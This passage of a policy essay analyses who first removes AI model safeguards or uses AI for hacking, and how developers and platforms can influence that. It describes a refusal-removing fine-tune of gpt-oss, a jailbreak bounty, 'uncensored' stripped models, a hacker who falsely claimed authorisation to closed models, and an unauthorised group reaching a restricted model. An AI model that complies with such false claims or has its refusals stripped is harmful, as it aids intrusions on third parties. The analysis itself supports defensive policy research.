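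Researchers can search stored internet traffic in the same way. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, stored two years of traffic sent to 5 million cloud addresses and later checked it for attacks on newly published flaws. In half of cases, they found attacks more than 30 days before the US government added the flaw to its list of flaws under attack. They warn that the first attack their sensors recorded may not be the first anywhere, and that important targets may be attacked sooner.

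A 312-day delay would be more than enough to eliminate researchers' apparent lead over criminals in multi-stage break-ins run largely by AI.

Capture-recapture can give a rough value for k, but it can't show whether any of the hidden attacks came before the first known one. Its estimate will also be too low if the same actors avoid every list, as a state does when it attacks quietly, demands no ransom and chooses victims who tell nobody.

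The lists for AI-driven attacks are not yet good enough for the method. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 reported attacks by November 17, 2026, and graded the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146. Only 57 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. So little overlap could mean that many attacks are missing, or just that security companies seldom write up each other's cases. The number of reported attacks rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026, but some of the increase may come from people looking harder.

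Criminals' own conversations are a further check. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful. Citing earlier research, they add that new kinds of attack rarely if ever start in this underground, which lacks the money and research skills. Academics, security companies and government agencies develop most of them.

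If ordinary criminals are seldom first, their secrecy can't be hiding many firsts. This supports the view that researchers usually demonstrate a capability before criminals use it. But Hughes and his co-authors left out states and organised crime groups, which have more money and better reasons to keep quiet. They also published in March 2026, before criminals could download models as strong as GLM-5.2.

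### Wrong dates, names and motives

Even a well-documented attack can have the wrong date. VulnCheck counts a flaw as published on the day its CVE entry appears. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said that some flaws appeared in public advisories first, then came under attack, and only later got an entry. An attacker who had only read the advisory would then appear to have exploited the flaw before it was public.

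Names are even less reliable in the first days or months. Reports that link a flaw to a ransomware group tend to come well after the first report of an attack. Some early attributions are wrong, as with the New York University prototype. The team had uploaded it without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

Motives are harder to check than dates. Most of the evidence about why Weidmann, Hartford and Z.ai acted comes from their own statements, and anyone who releases something risky has a reason to present it as a public service. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately, for example, gives up the publicity. A company's praise for openness is weaker evidence if openness also brings in customers, because the company sacrifices nothing by offering it.

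Companies that sell protection benefit from alarming figures. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security company. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT withdrew the paper after experts said it offered no evidence. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that it treated the malware Emotet as AI-driven although Emotet had not existed for years. Siegel replied that his team was revising the paper and that its main point was that AI use in ransomware was increasing.

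The figure would have been misleading even with better evidence, because a group that uses AI to translate its emails may still break into networks by hand. Announcements of a "first" also need to be read with care. Google and ESET both sell security products, and each has announced a first AI-driven attack of some kind. They may well be right, but a company announcing a first has an incentive to define the capability narrowly enough for its own case to qualify.

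### When going first becomes the proof of recklessness

People who know who went first may judge that person less cautious for having done so, which can make a selection effect appear where none exists. Suppose 100 people can remove safeguards and 10 of them are incautious. Over 20 releases, 20 different people come first, and 2 of them are incautious. The incautious are 10% of both groups, so caution made no difference to who came first. But if judges label more than 2 of the 20 incautious because they came first, the record will show a selection effect.

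Suppose a rater thinks that anyone who strips a model within hours must be a little reckless, and so classifies 6 of the 18 cautious first movers as incautious. The incautious now seem to make up 8 of the 20 first movers (40%) and 16 of the 100 people able to act (16%). They appear over-represented by a factor of 2.5, entirely because of the rater's misclassification.

If an early release leads to an attack, hindsight is likely to make observers judge the person responsible for the release more harshly than someone who took the same risk and was lucky. Observers can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a government tester or a professor must be careful.

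Whether a measure is circular depends on which kind of first it is meant to explain. Reporting a jailbreak privately is useful evidence of caution when studying who first found one, but useless when studying who first published one, because people who report privately have by definition not published.

### A study that could answer the question

Before the models came out, the organisers of a good study would commit to a list, such as the next 20 open-weight models above a certain size, and define what counts as a first. For safeguard removal, a first could be a modified copy that answers at least 80% of a fixed set of requests the original refuses. Fixing the list in advance would prevent anyone from choosing the releases that make the best stories. A similar list of withheld and closed models would cover reproduction and jailbreaking.

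The organisers would then date the first attempt, release and harmful use separately for each model. To find releases, they would test every modified copy on the main sharing sites, since a search for words such as "uncensored" misses any model whose maker doesn't use them. Private attempts are harder to trace, but developers, testers and hobbyists could deposit encrypted, time-stamped records of their work and open them later. This would let a careful laboratory prove that it was first without publishing anything at the time. Stored traffic and old files could help to date harmful use. The study should report a range of dates where the evidence doesn't settle on one.

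Researchers would need to measure caution before each release. To cover all three parts of caution, participants could estimate the chance that a stripped model would contribute to serious harm, say how much harm would be acceptable for a given benefit, and describe how they had shared risky work in the past. Raters who didn't know who had gone first would score the answers and check them against earlier public statements.

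Existing studies lack a comparison group. For each first mover, the organisers could choose five or ten people who had similar skill, hardware, access and free time when the model came out, and who had some use for a modified version. Comparing them with the first movers would show how much attempt rates vary with caution.

The result also has to exceed what chance would produce. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* shows how to calculate a baseline for software flaws. It treats the life of a flaw as six events in random order, subject to a few constraints. Any of four events can come first, with equal probability. The software's maker learns of the flaw before the first attack unless that attack is the first event, so this happens 75% of the time by chance alone. Pauley and colleagues compared such baselines with the flaws they had observed.

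| Order of events | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker learns of the flaw before the first attack | 75% | 90% |
| Flaw becomes public before the first attack | 67% | 90% |
| A way to exploit the flaw becomes public before the first attack | 50% | 39% |

The 90% in the first row is less impressive when compared with the baseline. In the last row, attackers acted before any public demonstration in 61% of cases, so researchers do not always demonstrate first in public. Some may have done so privately.

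The baseline for judging first movers' caution is the share of incautious people among everyone able to act. If that share is 10%, chance alone would produce five or more incautious first movers in 20 releases only about 4% of the time. A study that used five as its threshold would detect a true threefold over-representation about 76% of the time, but a twofold one only 37% of the time. Twenty releases are therefore enough to find a large effect but too few to rule out a moderate one. The evidence is weaker still if the same few people keep coming first, because 20 firsts by four people give a sample of only four people.

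Finally, the organisers could calculate how much concealment it would take to overturn their result. Suppose incautious people were 10% of those able to act and 30% of the known first movers. By the observed-share formula, their real share of first movers would be 10% only if their firsts were about 3.9 times as likely to become known as everyone else's. That is implausible for public releases, which other people can find, but quite possible for private attempts, since a careful laboratory may tell nobody about the kind of attempt a boastful hobbyist may report to a newspaper within hours.

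## Can developers and platforms change who goes first?

In the race model, who goes first depends on how many people can act, how quickly they act and who starts early. Developers can influence all three. They can attempt a capability themselves before release, give careful people a head start, or pay them to work faster. The sites that host models have less influence, because someone has already removed a model's safeguards by the time a modified copy appears there.

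### Testing a model before release

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one dangerous by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They did this because outsiders could do the same once they had the weights.

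They imitated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

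They compared the modified model with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open-weight models from other companies.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
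| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on a simulated network. Extra training in hacking made little difference to gpt-oss, mostly because it had more general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI rates a capability as "High" if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach that level. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company kept the modified versions private.

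The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because the team gave the harmful training only to gpt-oss. The study is less convincing about the most an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data and better tools might have raised the scores. An attacker could also keep trying, and the team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the hardest puzzles with 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably be too conspicuous on a live system, but a well-funded group could make them while searching public code for flaws.

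Outsiders soon did some of what the study had assumed they would. A jailbreaker got past the safeguards within hours of the release, and hobbyists published versions that no longer refused. OpenAI had allowed for this by basing its release decision on what the model could do without safeguards. Its researchers made the first attempt in private, while the company could still cancel the release, but the company could not control the first published jailbreak or the first harmful use.

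If developers ask only whether each new model is much more dangerous than those already available, risk can build up through many small increases. Ten releases that each add 3 points to a test score will add 30 points in total, without any developer taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the total risk as well.

### Giving defenders access first

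Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this ability would soon spread to developers who might be less careful with it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before that happened.

Project Glasswing admitted eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later expansion to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful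 attack on any of the added partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic therefore selected partners largely by how much they had to protect. Having a lot to protect doesn't guarantee that an organisation is careful, but it does give it a strong reason to fix the flaws it finds. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

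OpenAI has a similar policy. On November 5, 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that the model built working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, a step above High.

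Both programmes have led to security fixes. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

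These repairs are better evidence of benefit than the thousands of Glasswing findings that outsiders cannot trace to a published flaw. Some of the repairs might have happened anyway, since researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Despite the restrictions on Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since its release, Fortune (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's online location. The group was reportedly not using the model for attacks. Anthropic told reporters that the breach was confined to a contractor's systems and had not affected its own, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach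 of Claude Mythos*.

Admitting more defenders also gives outsiders more ways to reach the model. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. Such a breach is still much less serious than losing the weights, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder who is using a model on its own service.

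A narrow list also leaves out defenders who need help, such as Hugging Face when the safeguards on leading models blocked its investigation of the July break-in. Checking who a user is could solve this problem, but only if the checks are finished before an emergency.

### Paying for private reports

Bounties can get careful people to make their attempts sooner and give them a reason to keep the results private. Google received about three times as many exceptional reports of software flaws after it raised its top payment to $101,010. AI developers now offer money for jailbreaks too. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a prototype of its filters and make the model answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. By its account, 339 people took part and four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

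The challenge let people make their first attempts on a prototype, so Anthropic learned about its weaknesses before relying on the filters. The small number of winners suggests that a bounty for a difficult jailbreak mainly attracts people with unusual skill or persistence.

Money doesn't attract everyone. The jailbreaker who got past gpt-oss's safeguards published the result and did not enter OpenAI's $500,000 contest. Someone who wants an audience may prefer a public success to a confidential report, whatever the report pays.

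A bounty's effect on releases depends on whether it changes what people do with their results. In the earlier worked example, tripling the researchers' attempt rate to six a week cut the average wait for the first release from 6.4 days to 4.7, because they still released 10% of their successes. If the bounty also requires confidentiality, and this cuts the share they release to 2%, they make 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 releases a week. The average wait is then 6.9 days, slightly longer than without the bounty, and the developer receives many more private reports.

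The careless actors' share of first releases also rises, from 82% to 88%, because the researchers have become more discreet. A successful bounty can therefore make everyone safer even if the selection effect on releases looks worse.

### Removing modified models

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes Hugging Face's ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. When a model's safeguards have been removed, it is hard to decide what the model is designed for. The safeguards may have blocked both malware and erotic fiction, and removing them doesn't show which the producer wanted.

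In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same producer still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, and that other producers were openly marketing models for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

If the name was the reason for removal, the producer could comply by renaming the model. The weights would be just as dangerous, though people looking for a hacking model might find them less easily. Testing what each model will do would be a better basis for removal, but the site would have many models to test. In July, more than 6,500 carried labels such as "uncensored".

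Hugging Face also relies on users to report models. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion, which could alert people who want to save a copy of the model before the site removes it.

Users have moved banned image-generating models to another site on a large scale. Civitai, a site for sharing such models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban those made to depict real people, many of which had been used to make non-consensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before removing the models, which also gave these users time to copy them.

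Copies make the problem harder because a site that deletes the original must still find the rest, and it can do nothing about those on private machines. As with the unilateralist's curse, a single person with a copy can keep it available if they think it should be.

Removal therefore comes too late to affect the first attempt or the first release. It could still delay harmful use by people who depend on a convenient copy, as many seem to. Nobody has measured how much, but researchers could, for example, count the new applications that use a model before and after its removal, then compare the change with that for similar models that stayed up.

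### Is restriction pointless?

The strongest case against these restrictions is that open-weight models soon offer the same capabilities to everyone. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should focus on making public and private systems more secure.

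Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker carelessly edited his CV on a server he had compromised, which revealed his name. He told the models that his work was authorised, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten violations. Uren concludes that a model cannot tell a criminal's request from a professional's without knowing more about the user.

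This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it partly supports vetted access. If the request doesn't reveal the user's purpose, a developer has more reason to check who is asking. But the check would be useful only for capabilities the user can't get elsewhere, and Uren believes an ordinary hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that restricting the wrong models can help attackers. Attackers who use a closed model leave records with its developer that may later reveal their methods and targets, while those who run GLM-5.2 privately leave no such records. Saxe therefore objects to keeping defenders from a closely monitored model while attackers can download an unmonitored one. He would distribute the best models widely among defenders and their suppliers, even if attackers sometimes got access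 too.

A restriction can still be useful if it is temporary. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start, and say that comparable models were available to malicious actors within five months. The programmer jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, makes a similar argument about GLM-5.3 Flash, which runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Defenders can use frontier models to find and repair flaws faster than people could alone, but they have to do so before attackers make full use of cheaper models.

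Uren and Saxe could accept much of this. Both want defenders to move quickly, and Saxe complains that too few of them have the best tools. The disagreement is about whether keeping a model from the public for a few months allows enough repairs to justify shutting out defenders who are not on the list.

A head start may achieve little if defenders fix only some of their flaws. Suppose an attacker could enter a company's network through any of ten flaws. If the company has an independent 50% chance of fixing each one during the head start, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one remains, and even with a 95% chance of fixing each, that figure is 40%. The attacker still needs some effort to find a remaining flaw, but a head start protects much better if defenders can fix nearly all of them. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected the restrictions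 to give well-resourced organisations only a temporary advantage, because securing critical infrastructure may take years while AI capabilities advance over months.

Researchers could settle the dispute by testing GLM-5.3 on two versions of the same widely used programs, one from April 2026 and one from the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights. If the model could exploit far fewer flaws in the August versions, and most users had installed them, defenders would have used the head start well. Researchers would also need to know how many of the fixes came from Glasswing and how many more a wider release would have produced.

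Attack records could provide a second test of whether withholding Mythos Preview held attackers back. If it did, successful attacks should have risen after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, especially against organisations without early access. If weaker open-weight models already gave attackers most of what they needed, the rate should have changed little. The test would have to compare Anthropic's partners with equally attractive targets that lacked early access, because Anthropic chose its partners partly for the damage an attack on them would cause.

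The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's browser test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, so the open-weight model had nearly caught up on that task. But Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, according to the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*. Defenders may have fixed the important flaws, the danger may have been exaggerated, or attackers may have been using the model unobserved, as one would expect from Saxe's argument about private use.

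The PHP flaws and several other serious disclosures came later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position, though he also thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working. The PHP case shows how much can be missed despite a head start. Nobody is known to have reported a working attack until August, four months after Glasswing began, and the fix came out in October, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3.
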